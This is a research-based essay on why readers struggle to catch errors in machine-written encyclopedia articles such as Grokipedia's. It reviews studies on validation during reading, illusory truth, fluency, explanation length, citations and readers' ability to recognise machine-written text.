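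This protection is real, but readers have few ways to apply it to reference works. These mostly state facts without arguing for them, so the reader rarely has a chain of reasoning to test. Checking a claim for coherence requires a belief that it could conflict with, and people consult an encyclopedia because they lack such beliefs. Even a reader who has the relevant belief must recall it. Sperber and colleagues think that people compare a claim only with the small part of their knowledge that they use to understand it. The reader of the Feist entry would have to open the citation and notice its date.

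A reader who notices a conflict between a source and their own beliefs has to decide which is wrong, and that depends partly on how much they trust the source. Someone who half-remembers the right date will probably accept a different one from an encyclopedia they regard as an authority. On Sperber's account this is often sensible. It usually leads to the truth when the encyclopedia is good, but with a machine-written one the reader may replace a true belief with a false one.

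## Checking claims against one's own knowledge while reading

Content vigilance depends on people noticing when a claim conflicts with something they know. As people read, they routinely compare the text with the knowledge and beliefs that come to mind, which psychologists who study reading call "validation". This check can fail because relevant knowledge doesn't always come to mind.

### How validation works

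Anne Cook and Edward O'Brien's Resonance-Integration-Validation (RI-Val) model divides the process into three automatic steps. The words first activate memories that overlap enough with the text (resonance). The reader then links the new information to whatever has become active (integration) and compares the two for consistency (validation). The steps can continue after the reader has moved on to later sentences.

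*Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information*, Salovich's 2022 doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, gives the example of the false statement "Narcolepsy is the term for an inability to sleep". Reading it will activate memories about sleep and medical conditions. If "insomnia" is among them, the reader can notice the mismatch. Otherwise narcolepsy will seem to fit, because it is a medical condition related to sleep. Someone who knows what insomnia is can still miss the error, because validation uses only the memories that the text has activated.

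Reading speeds provide evidence that people check claims against what they know as they read. They slow down at a sentence that contradicts a well-known fact, such as one denying that George Washington was elected the first US president. They are less sensitive to contradictions within a text. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes an experiment in which historically false sentences strongly disrupted reading. Sentences that contradicted an earlier part of the text slowed readers immediately only if they were also historically false. Someone reading a long article may therefore miss that two statements are incompatible unless one of them also conflicts with something they already know.

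### Checking without meaning to

People who slow down at a false sentence might be checking it on purpose. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann introduced the epistemic Stroop task in 2009 to find out whether validation is involuntary. In the original Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, which is hard when the word spells a different colour, because they can't help reading it. In the epistemic version, participants read a statement one word at a time and then answer a question unrelated to its truth, such as whether the last word is correctly written. They take longer to answer "yes" after a false statement. Apparently they have already begun to reject the statement, and this interferes with giving a positive answer.

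Abendroth and Richter used this task to separate the effects of knowledge from those of belief, which people can hold without much evidence. They wrote one true and one false claim supporting each side of 14 disputed topics, including biofuels and vegan diets for children. The true claim in favour of biofuels was that replacing fossil fuels with biomass can reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and the false one was that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. Participants gave their view on each topic before they saw the claims.

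In the first Stroop experiment, 84 people had to say whether the last word of each claim appeared in blue. When it did, they took an average of 523 milliseconds to answer after a false claim and 473 after a true one. Among claims that went against their beliefs, they answered about 63 milliseconds more slowly after false ones than after true ones. Among claims that fit their beliefs, the difference was about 8 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 226 people found differences of about 74 and 25 milliseconds, and again only the larger one was significant.

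People seem to check claims involuntarily, and to check welcome ones less. But the evidence for the effect of belief is fairly weak. In both experiments, the test of whether belief changed the effect of truth only narrowly reached statistical significance, and a general delay after unwelcome claims appeared only in the first.

Abendroth and Richter also asked people directly whether the claims were true. The table shows how often they said yes.

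| Claim | 73 students | 50 online participants | 226 online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, fits the person's beliefs | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| True, goes against them | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| False, fits the person's beliefs | 56% | 60% | 47% |
| False, goes against them | 37% | 29% | 31% |

In the two smaller groups, people accepted false claims that fitted their beliefs about as often as true claims that didn't. But they were no worse at telling true from false among the claims that fitted their beliefs. In the largest group, the discernment score (d′) calculated from the averages was about 0.92 for claims that fitted people's beliefs and 0.80 for claims that didn't. Beliefs mainly changed how readily people accepted claims. A reader who shares an article's slant will therefore accept more of its errors, while a reader who dislikes the slant will catch more errors but also reject more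 true claims.

The 226 participants also answered a multiple-choice question about the fact behind each claim. They got 75% of these questions right but still accepted 47% of the false claims that suited them. Knowing the relevant fact reduced the odds of a wrong judgement by only about a quarter. The test may overstate what people knew, since a guess among the three options would be right a third of the time. Knowing the fact also didn't always show whether the claim was true. For example, one question asked what children need calcium for, while the claim was that a vegan diet is healthy because the calcium in animal products harms them.

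### When readers know better

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, give the example of readers who see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean but later show they know it is the Pacific. They tested whether graduate students in biology and history would make such mistakes in their own fields. Expertise reduced the illusion but did not eliminate it.

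An error that a reader misses can also affect what they say later. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing both correct and incorrect information about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. The readers used the stories in their answers, repeating errors as well as facts. Some reported that they had known the false answers before the experiment.

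In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues tested whether people repeat errors from stories even when they have known the right answers. They asked people general knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, some people gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had previously answered correctly. Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

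Several obvious remedies fail. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, and then tried stories written for 11-year-olds, which should have left more attention free for checking. Neither change reduced the students' reliance on the errors, according to *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* found that people who were given more time to read the stories repeated more of the errors. Studying the correct answers shortly before reading did help, but recalling them from memory did not, according to *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*.

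Readers later repeated fewer errors when Fazio and Marsh told them to mark, sentence by sentence, whether the text contained an error. The researchers concluded that readers "need a constant reminder to monitor for errors".

All of these experiments used fiction, which gives people a reason to suspend disbelief. Readers of an encyclopedia expect it to be accurate and want to learn from it, which might equally make them more careful or less careful.

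### Reading as a fact-checker

The strongest evidence that critical reading works comes from experiments in which people are asked to find errors as they read. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (2013), Rapp, Hinze and colleagues gave students at Northwestern University a 19-page story whose characters discuss 16 everyday topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. Each copy contained accurate information about eight of the topics and inaccurate information about the other eight. Afterwards the students judged whether statements about the same topics were true in everyday life.

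Students with no special instructions misjudged 29% of the statements on topics where the story was wrong and 14.5% of those on topics where it was right. A group that read an unrelated story also misjudged about 14.5%. Reading the false passages therefore doubled the error rate, while reading the true ones made no difference.

In the clearest test, Rapp and colleagues removed the characters' supporting arguments from the story and divided 96 students into three groups. One group read the story, the second corrected its errors in pencil, and the third only highlighted the errors.

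| Statements misjudged afterwards | Reading only | Correcting errors | Highlighting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topics the story got wrong | 19.5% | 8.6% | 12.5% |
| On topics the story got right | 9.4% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

In the groups that looked for errors, the false passages did no measurable harm overall. On average, these students marked 5.3 of the eight false passages and only 0.7 of the eight true ones. Their d′ was about 1.8, compared with 1.10 for Reader B in the worked example. People who know a subject and are looking for mistakes can distinguish false passages from true ones well.

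The correcting group still marked an average of only 5.7 of the eight false passages, although 92% of the answers in an earlier survey of similar students had been right. When these students missed an error, they misjudged the matching statement 27% of the time, no less often than students who had simply read the story. When they had marked the error, they misjudged the statement 4% of the time. Part of this difference probably comes from knowledge, because people tend to catch errors on the topics they know best and would have judged those statements correctly anyway. But these results provide no evidence that a critical attitude protects readers from the errors they fail to notice.

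The correcting group also took longer, spending about 24 minutes on the story compared with just under 20 for the group that only read it. The benefit remained after Rapp and colleagues adjusted for this difference, so it did not come simply from spending more time on the text.

### Rating accuracy instead of interest

The experiments in the first chapter of Salovich's dissertation, also published with Anya Kirsch and David Rapp in 2022, gave people a much lighter instruction and used single statements instead of a story. In the first experiment, 171 people recruited online read statements based on 81 facts, some easy (the capital of France) and some hard (the location of the US Naval Academy). For a third of the facts, people read a true statement, and for another third, a false one, such as "The largest planet in the solar system is Saturn". For the rest, they read a statement about something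 related, so the researchers could see what people could answer without help or interference. One group rated how interesting each statement was, and the other rated how accurate it was. Both groups knew that some of the statements were false. They then answered open questions about all 81 facts.

| Answers on the later test | Rated interest | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy facts, false statement read: repeated the error | 15% | 8% |
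| Easy facts, false statement read: answered correctly | 65% | 78% |
| Easy facts, related statement read: answered correctly | 76% | 82% |
| Hard facts, false statement read: repeated the error | 24% | 19% |
| Hard facts, false statement read: answered correctly | 26% | 25% |
| Hard facts, related statement read: answered correctly | 28% | 29% |

For easy facts, rating accuracy roughly halved the number of repeated errors and raised correct answers by 13 percentage points. The gain in correct answers matters because people can avoid repeating errors just by leaving more questions blank, as some did in other experiments after a warning. But better handling of false statements may not explain all 13 points. The accuracy group also did 6 points better on easy facts when they had read nothing relevant, so they may have known a little more or tried harder on the test. A fairer comparison uses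 each group's score on those facts as its baseline. By that measure, false statements lowered correct answers by 11 points in the interest group and 4 in the accuracy group.

For hard facts, rating the statements' accuracy made no significant difference to how often participants repeated errors, and it didn't increase correct answers at all. Most participants didn't know these facts, so they had nothing to compare the statements with. After reading a false statement, people who would otherwise have left the question blank or given another wrong answer gave the one they had read. Correct answers were already few, and the false statements hardly reduced them. When participants hadn't read the false answer, they gave it only 4 or 5% of the time. Someone who consults an encyclopedia about an unfamiliar subject similarly has little knowledge to check it against.

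Salovich's next experiments tested whether people need to assess every statement. In the second, 78 participants rated some statements for interest and others for accuracy, in random order. They repeated 9% of the errors about easy facts, whichever rating they had given. This could mean that thinking about accuracy had spread to all the statements, or that thinking about interest had. The third experiment tested these explanations by comparing three groups, with 224 people in all. After reading false statements about easy facts, people who rated only interest repeated the error 16% of the time, those who rated only accuracy 7%, and those who did both about 8%. Salovich calls this spread of thinking about accuracy an evaluative mindset. For hard facts, the three groups again didn't differ significantly.

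Prompting people on about every second statement, as in the mixed group, may therefore be enough to keep them checking, which is encouraging for critical reading. But half of the statements in that group were false. A reader of an encyclopedia article gets no prompts and may read fifty true claims before reaching a false one. The experiments don't show how long the mindset would last under those conditions.

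Salovich thinks rating accuracy works because it makes people recall what they know. A reader who sees "Saturn" where the correct answer is Jupiter thinks of Jupiter, stores both, and later finds Jupiter easier to remember. People can sometimes reject a falsehood without recalling the truth, as when a sentence calls macadamia a berry and the two words don't go together. But that alone wouldn't explain why the accuracy group gave more correct answers. If Salovich is right, checking a claim helps partly because readers practice recalling the right answer, which they can do only if they already know it.

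### Does one obvious error put readers on guard?

An obvious mistake in a text might put readers on guard without any instruction. Elizabeth Loftus (1979) showed people slides of a wallet-snatching and then gave them a written account with several details changed. For some participants, the account also contained a blatant error. Of the 23 people who read that error, 21 rejected it on the final memory test. They also resisted the subtler errors better than people who hadn't seen the blatant one. Researchers often took this as evidence that noticing one obvious error works like a warning.

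That finding no longer looks secure. *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* (O'Donnell and Chan, 2025) reports a close replication and a modified version of the experiment, both with large samples. Neither reproduced the original results. People were not immune to the blatant error, and in most analyses, seeing it did not significantly protect them against the other errors. *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* (Loftus, 2025) discusses the failed replication in the same issue of the journal.

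Both studies tested memory for an event that participants had just watched, so neither shows directly what happens when a reader finds an absurd claim in an encyclopedia. Someone who reads in Grokipedia that PolitiFact's founder managed the White Sox may well become suspicious of the rest of the entry, but that is not guaranteed. Even a suspicious reader would still not know the correct facts, such as which college the founder attended.

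### How many errors a reader can catch

To catch an error by validation, a reader must have some knowledge that conflicts with it, and that knowledge must come to mind while they are reading. The chance of catching an error is therefore a product:

P(catch) = P(has the relevant knowledge) × P(it comes to mind and the reader notices the mismatch, given that they have it).

If a reader knows enough to spot 20% of an article's errors and notices half of those, they will catch 10% of the errors (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). These values are illustrative, but the experiments give some idea of what realistic ones might be.

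In Rapp and colleagues' preliminary survey, students chose the right version of the story's assertions 92% of the time. In the first fact-checking experiment, students corrected an average of 4.25 of the eight false passages, or 53%, which implies that they noticed about 58% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. In the later experiment, students who corrected the story marked 71%, which implies about 77%. The true figures may be a little higher, because the survey offered only two choices and some of the right answers were probably guesses. Someone reading an encyclopedia for information would probably notice fewer errors, because these students were looking for them in a text where half of the key assertions were false.

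How familiar the subject is makes an even bigger difference. Without having read anything relevant, participants in Salovich's first experiment correctly answered 79% of the easy questions and 29% of the hard ones. If readers noticed mismatches between the text and their own knowledge as often as Rapp's fact-checkers did, they would catch between 46% and 61% of errors about facts as familiar as the easy ones, but only 17% to 22% of errors about facts as obscure as the hard ones.

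If a Grokipedia article of average length makes one checkable claim every twenty words, it makes about 370 claims, and about seven of them would be false at the rate the LLMpedia audit found. A reader who catches 10% of errors would find fewer than one of the seven on average and, if the catches are independent, would have a 48% chance of finding none. An article with no errors would be only about twice as likely to produce that result, so finding none is weak evidence that the article is sound, though the reader might reasonably conclude that it is.

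Reading more carefully can raise only the second term of the product, the chance of noticing a mismatch. Even if this reader noticed every mismatch, they would catch only 20% of the errors. Learning about the subject would raise that limit, but people usually open an encyclopedia because they don't yet know the subject.

To catch an error from their own knowledge, readers need to know about the specific claim that is false, and the false claims may be the ones they know least about. Suppose a reader already knows half the material in an article, mostly the famous parts. If the errors are mostly in the obscure details, as seems likely when a language model wrote the article, the reader may know enough to catch far fewer than half of them.

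The calculation is too pessimistic in some cases, because readers can question a false claim without knowing the exact fact that the article gets wrong. Anyone who knows that Bill Adair has spent his career in journalism has reason to doubt that he played baseball for 19 years. Readers can catch some errors, such as the Feist entry's impossible citation, without any prior knowledge. People also often look up subjects they already know something about, to refresh their memory or settle a detail.

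Specialists do much better. A reader who knows enough to recognize 90% of an article's errors, and notices 60% of those, would catch 54% of all the errors, more than five times as many as the reader in the first example. They would still miss nearly half, and Rapp's results suggest that reading critically would make little difference for those errors.

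## Smooth prose, length and citations as signs of truth

Readers who can't check a claim against their own knowledge often decide how much to believe it by how the text reads and looks. Language models can easily produce smooth sentences, long explanations and many citations, whether or not the facts are right.

### How ease becomes belief

Fluency is how easy a text feels to read. A sentence can feel easy because it is coherent, because the reader has seen the claim before, or merely because the print is clear. People notice this ease more readily than its cause, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. They therefore tend to take ease as a sign that a claim is familiar or makes sense, and rate the claim as truer. This is often reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one and deserves more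 belief.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the print, to separate ease of reading from coherence. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as guessing would predict, and the easier-to-read ones more often.

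*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) puts the effect at a tiny 0.13 standard deviations. Other ways of making a statement easier to process have also made it more convincing. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". But *Processing of veracity cues* points out that researchers have studied such effects far less than those of repetition.

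### Repetition

People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements, perhaps rating how interesting each one is, and later judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect of repetition on judged truth was 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Reber and Unkelbach report an experiment with 71 students and 120 statements so obscure that their actual truth made no difference to the answers. The students judged repeated statements true 58.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

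Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 standard deviations and in false ones by 0.33, but the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. Repetition therefore seems to change how readily people accept claims, without making them much better or worse at telling true from false. If it shifted Reader B, from the worked example, as much as it shifted those 71 students, Reader B's discernment (d′) would stay at 1.10, but Reader B would flag only 51% of the false claims instead of 60%, and 14% of the true ones instead of 20%.

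Someone who reads an encyclopedia article and then asks a chatbot about the same subject may meet the same false claim twice, in different words. In the few tests that rephrased the statements, the illusory truth effect was at least as large as with exact repetition. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary factual statements (0.41). Most studies use trivia, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, and trivia is closer than headlines to what an encyclopedia contains.

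### Whether knowledge wins

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio, Elizabeth Marsh and two colleagues found that repetition made people somewhat more inclined to call statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" true, even when they knew the correct answer (here, the Pacific). Researchers had long assumed that repetition would have no effect on people with such knowledge. The finding doesn't mean that participants came to believe the false statements.

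Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what happens in the reader's mind. In a knowledge-first model, the reader searches memory for a relevant fact and relies on fluency only if the search fails. In a fluency-first model, a strong enough feeling of ease settles the matter before knowledge comes into play. Let K be the chance that the reader retrieves the fact, F the chance that fluency prompts the answer "true", and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither applies. The chance of calling a false statement true is then

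knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

The models make similar predictions about unfamiliar facts but very different ones about familiar facts. The table shows what happens if, for illustration, repetition raises F from 10% to 30% and G is 50%.

| False statement judged true | Reader retrieves the fact 10% of the time | Reader retrieves the fact 90% of the time |
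|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, new statement | 49.5% | 5.5% |
| Knowledge first, repeated statement | 58.5% | 6.5% |
| Fluency first, new statement | 50.5% | 14.5% |
| Fluency first, repeated statement | 61.5% | 33.5% |

The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better than the knowledge-first model did. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that comparison. Its version of the knowledge-first model takes into account that people find it harder to retrieve knowledge that refutes a false statement than knowledge that confirms a true one. With this change, the two models explained the existing data about equally well.

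Two new experiments then favoured the knowledge-first model. In the first, 198 people saw true statements, plausible falsehoods and highly implausible ones. Repetition increased "true" judgements by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 standard deviations respectively. In the second, 126 students first read either an irrelevant sentence or a helpful reminder. The reminder before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. The reminders made the students much better at telling true from false, but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model fitted the second experiment's results better than its rival did, though imperfectly.

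Knowledge therefore seems to weaken the effect of repetition without reliably removing it. Studies disagree about whether repetition makes extremely implausible claims seem truer. Ye and colleagues cite experiments that found no reliable effect, while *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites others that found one. Few errors in reference works are that implausible. Both models predict that fluency will affect readers' judgements on unfamiliar subjects, where they have no facts to recall.

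### Judging accuracy from the start

The most encouraging result for critical readers in Ye and colleagues' analysis is that repetition had little later effect on people who judged the truth of each statement when they first read it. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with no effect. It was 0.42 when participants did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read or listened. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no illusory truth effect when people focused on accuracy, in settings with either much or little advertising.

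This fits Salovich's finding that rating accuracy reduces the repetition of errors about familiar facts. A general warning that some statements might be false did not significantly reduce the effect in Ye and colleagues' analysis. Reading for longer didn't reduce it either, and may have increased it. Readers apparently have to judge the individual claims, and even then the benefit seems to fade after about two days.

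Judging accuracy also doesn't protect readers whose first judgement is wrong. A reader can follow the instruction to judge an obscure false date, find nothing wrong with it and accept it. Seeing the date again may add little to their belief, but they already believe it. Thinking about accuracy doesn't cancel every effect of presentation either. The colour of the print swayed Reber and Schwarz's students even though they were judging truth.

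Clear information about a statement's source may outweigh a weak sense that the statement is easy to process. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants learned whether each statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. They relied on this information, and adding pictures that should have made the statements easier to process had no effect on their judgements. Repetition increases fluency more than pictures do, and an earlier study found that it still influenced people who received explicit advice about whether a statement was true.

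### When ease is a sound guide

Experiments make fluency look like a mistake because experimenters deliberately break its connection with truth. Reber and Unkelbach defend it as a sensible cue in ordinary life. They start from Bayes' theorem:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) ÷ [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)].

Here p(true) is the share of true statements among those a person has encountered. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The formula then reduces to p(true | fluent) = p(true), so a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false if most of the statements the person has encountered are true.

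They give two main reasons to think that most claims people encounter are true. The first is that speakers usually say what they believe. The second is that the Great Pyramid, for example, has only one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so people should meet the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one, unless a specific falsehood has caught on. They also use encyclopedias as an example, citing a comparison of Wikipedia with a professionally reviewed cancer database in which inaccuracies made up less than 2% of both.

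By this standard, which only requires judgements to be right more often than chance, trusting fluent statements in Grokipedia is also justified, since most of its claims held up in the LLMpedia audit. But if true and false claims are equally fluent, a fluent claim is no more likely to be true than any other claim in the article.

Smooth wording can help a reader find errors only if true claims are smoothly worded more often than false ones. That may well be so across texts by many different people, as Maynard's hypothesis assumes. Suppose that 80% of the claims in such a collection are true, and that 70% of the true claims and 35% of the false ones are smoothly worded. A smooth claim then has an 89% chance of being true and a clumsy one 65%. Now suppose a language model writes everything, with the same error rate, and words 95% of both true and false claims smoothly. Smooth and clumsy claims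 then both have an 80% chance of being true. A reader who still gives smooth claims an 89% chance will overestimate their reliability by nine percentage points.

The numbers in this example are invented, but any reader who learned from human writing to treat polished prose as a sign of accuracy will likewise overestimate the accuracy of a model that polishes everything.

Machine text could also undermine the argument about the pyramid. People who guess a date will probably guess different ones, but a model may give the same wrong date to everyone who asks, and other chatbots may then copy it from a published article. A single falsehood could become common enough to feel familiar.

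People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. Reber and Unkelbach describe a training experiment in which the easily legible statements were always false and the less legible ones always true. Participants later judged new statements truer when they were harder to read. Silva and colleagues found this reversal harder to produce when the ease came from repetition than from colour. The training also worked because participants could tell which practice statements were false, such as that aluminium is heavier than gold, and readers of an encyclopedia seldom get such feedback.

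### Whether machine text feels easy

People who argue that smooth AI prose is seductive often treat grammar, readability scores and felt ease as the same thing. Prose is grammatically smooth if its sentences are well formed and follow from one another, and language models reliably produce such prose. A readability score usually comes from a formula based on the lengths of words and sentences, so shuffling the words within every sentence would make a text incomprehensible without changing its score. Felt ease depends on what the reader already knows and has read, so a chemist may easily read a paragraph that a historian can't follow.

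Grokipedia's early articles were grammatical but scored as harder to read than Wikipedia's. If readers also found them harder to read, that difficulty would have made them slightly more sceptical of Grokipedia than of Wikipedia. A chatbot's three-sentence answer may be much easier to read than either, so a result for one kind of machine text may not hold for another.

Ease of reading also seems to affect belief more when it is surprising. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which the effect was especially strong for very fluent statements that followed a series of moderately fluent ones. In an article that is equally smooth throughout, no sentence stands out like this. The laboratory effects of colour and rhyme, which were already small, may therefore overstate how much smoothness affects someone reading a whole article.

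A direct test would give readers smooth and awkward versions of the same machine-written article, with the same true and false claims in both. It would measure how well readers tell true claims from false ones separately from how readily they believe claims overall. The experiments on colour, rhyme and repetition did not do this, so applying their results to AI prose is an extrapolation.

### Longer explanations

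The evidence on length is more direct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the questions were trivia and multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and between 50% and 63% of the answers were right.

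For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how the model explained its answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Different participants saw different explanations of the same answer, so long explanations were no more likely than short ones to accompany a correct answer.

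Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is an effect with how likely they are if there is none. The data were 25 times more likely if confidence differed between long and short explanations than if it didn't. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was more than 100. These figures indicate that an effect probably exists but don't measure its size.

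Longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Like repetition, length made people more willing to believe both right and wrong answers.

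The other participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. That is a d′ of roughly 0.3, well below even Reader A's 0.51. The models' internal probabilities did much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the wording of the explanations left out useful information about which answers were doubtful. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the expressed confidence matched the model's internal confidence, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, though, probably because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

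Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. A longer explanation might improve a specialist's discernment by offering more chances to spot a mistake. Longer explanations also add reasons as well as words, so people may have been responding to the reasons rather than to fluency. It isn't foolish to have more confidence in an answer that comes with reasons, but a language model can produce them for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one, and these readers couldn't tell the difference. An encyclopedia article is also many times longer than anything they read, and it isn't clear that confidence would keep rising with length.

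### Citations, including random ones

A citation is a better sign of reliability than smooth prose, because a reader can open it. But its presence alone may also increase trust. In a March 2024 study reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number, and participants could see its web address by moving the mouse over it.

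| Citations shown | Average trust | Standard deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 2.46 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 2.26 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 2.22 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust by about 0.16 standard deviations and five raised it by about 0.19, but the difference between one and five was not significant. Trust was already high without citations. The tests treated the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the results look more certain than they are.

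Some participants saw random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that even these raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, including citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher for answers with random citations than for answers with none. Participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones, so some evidently noticed that something was wrong.

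Participants checked the citations for only about a tenth of the answers that had any. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking seems to have removed any advantage the random citations gave. But people who are already suspicious may be more likely to check, so the lower trust may have come before the checking. Discovering an irrelevant citation didn't noticeably reduce trust in the chatbot's next few answers.

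Ding and colleagues chose the relevant citations by searching Google for pages related to each finished answer and attaching the top results, so even these weren't the model's sources. Such a page may contradict the answer or fail to mention its main claim, like the citation in Grokipedia's Feist entry. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it shows that citations slightly raise trust but not whether they make people believe more false claims.

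### Experienced evaluators

People asked to evaluate AI answers might be expected to look past presentation. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how three members of their team rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written which. The three evaluators assessed responses to 23 prompts over three rounds, and two other team members analysed their scores and comments.

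The evaluators often treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386. The analysts thought Gemini's extra text and many references gave only an illusion of validity, and the evaluators did not always criticise this. In the last round, the prompts asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly stated that the charter didn't exist, then listed supposed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this, even though their task in that round was to report errors.

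Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators become worse at recognising errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Their study can't establish this, because they didn't vary fluency while keeping the content the same, and they report no effect sizes. Long answers differed from short ones in what they covered as well as how they read. An evaluator who prefers a fuller answer may find it more useful, and in the second round the form covered satisfaction as well as accuracy.

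Evaluators also sometimes gave low scores to correct answers with credible references, and they frequently disagreed with one another. They confused the criteria too, marking an answer down for correctness when their complaint was that it lacked depth. The study had only three evaluators, all colleagues of the people interpreting their scores, so it can show that experienced readers sometimes reward length and references in a faulty answer, but not how often they do so or how much smooth prose contributes.

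## Knowing and remembering that the author is a machine

Readers who can't judge a claim by its content, and who know that fluent prose can be unreliable, can still consider who wrote it. Sperber and colleagues describe this as source vigilance. It protects readers from a machine-written article only if they realise that a machine wrote it, give its claims less weight for that reason, and still remember where the claims came from when they recall them weeks later.

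### Recognising machine text

Visitors to Grokipedia can easily find out that a language model wrote the articles. But the same text may reach people through a chatbot, a student's essay or a website that has copied it, and then the writing is their only clue to who or what wrote it.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of short news texts from 1,054 people. Participants used two sliders to rate whether a human or a machine had written each text and whether it was legitimate or fake. The machine texts came from six language models, ranging from GPT-4 to small models that anyone can download. Average authorship ratings for human and machine texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and texts from all six models were rated close to the midpoint of the scale. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts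 but fell after about 30, and participants increasingly called texts fake.

The comparison with human writing is weak for a sample of this size, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements were divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly −0.25 to 0.33. The study could therefore have missed a modest ability to recognise machine text. The similarity between models rests on more data. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a smaller analysis from the same platform, had reported that GPT-4's text seemed far more human than that of other models, but this difference did not appear in the larger analysis.

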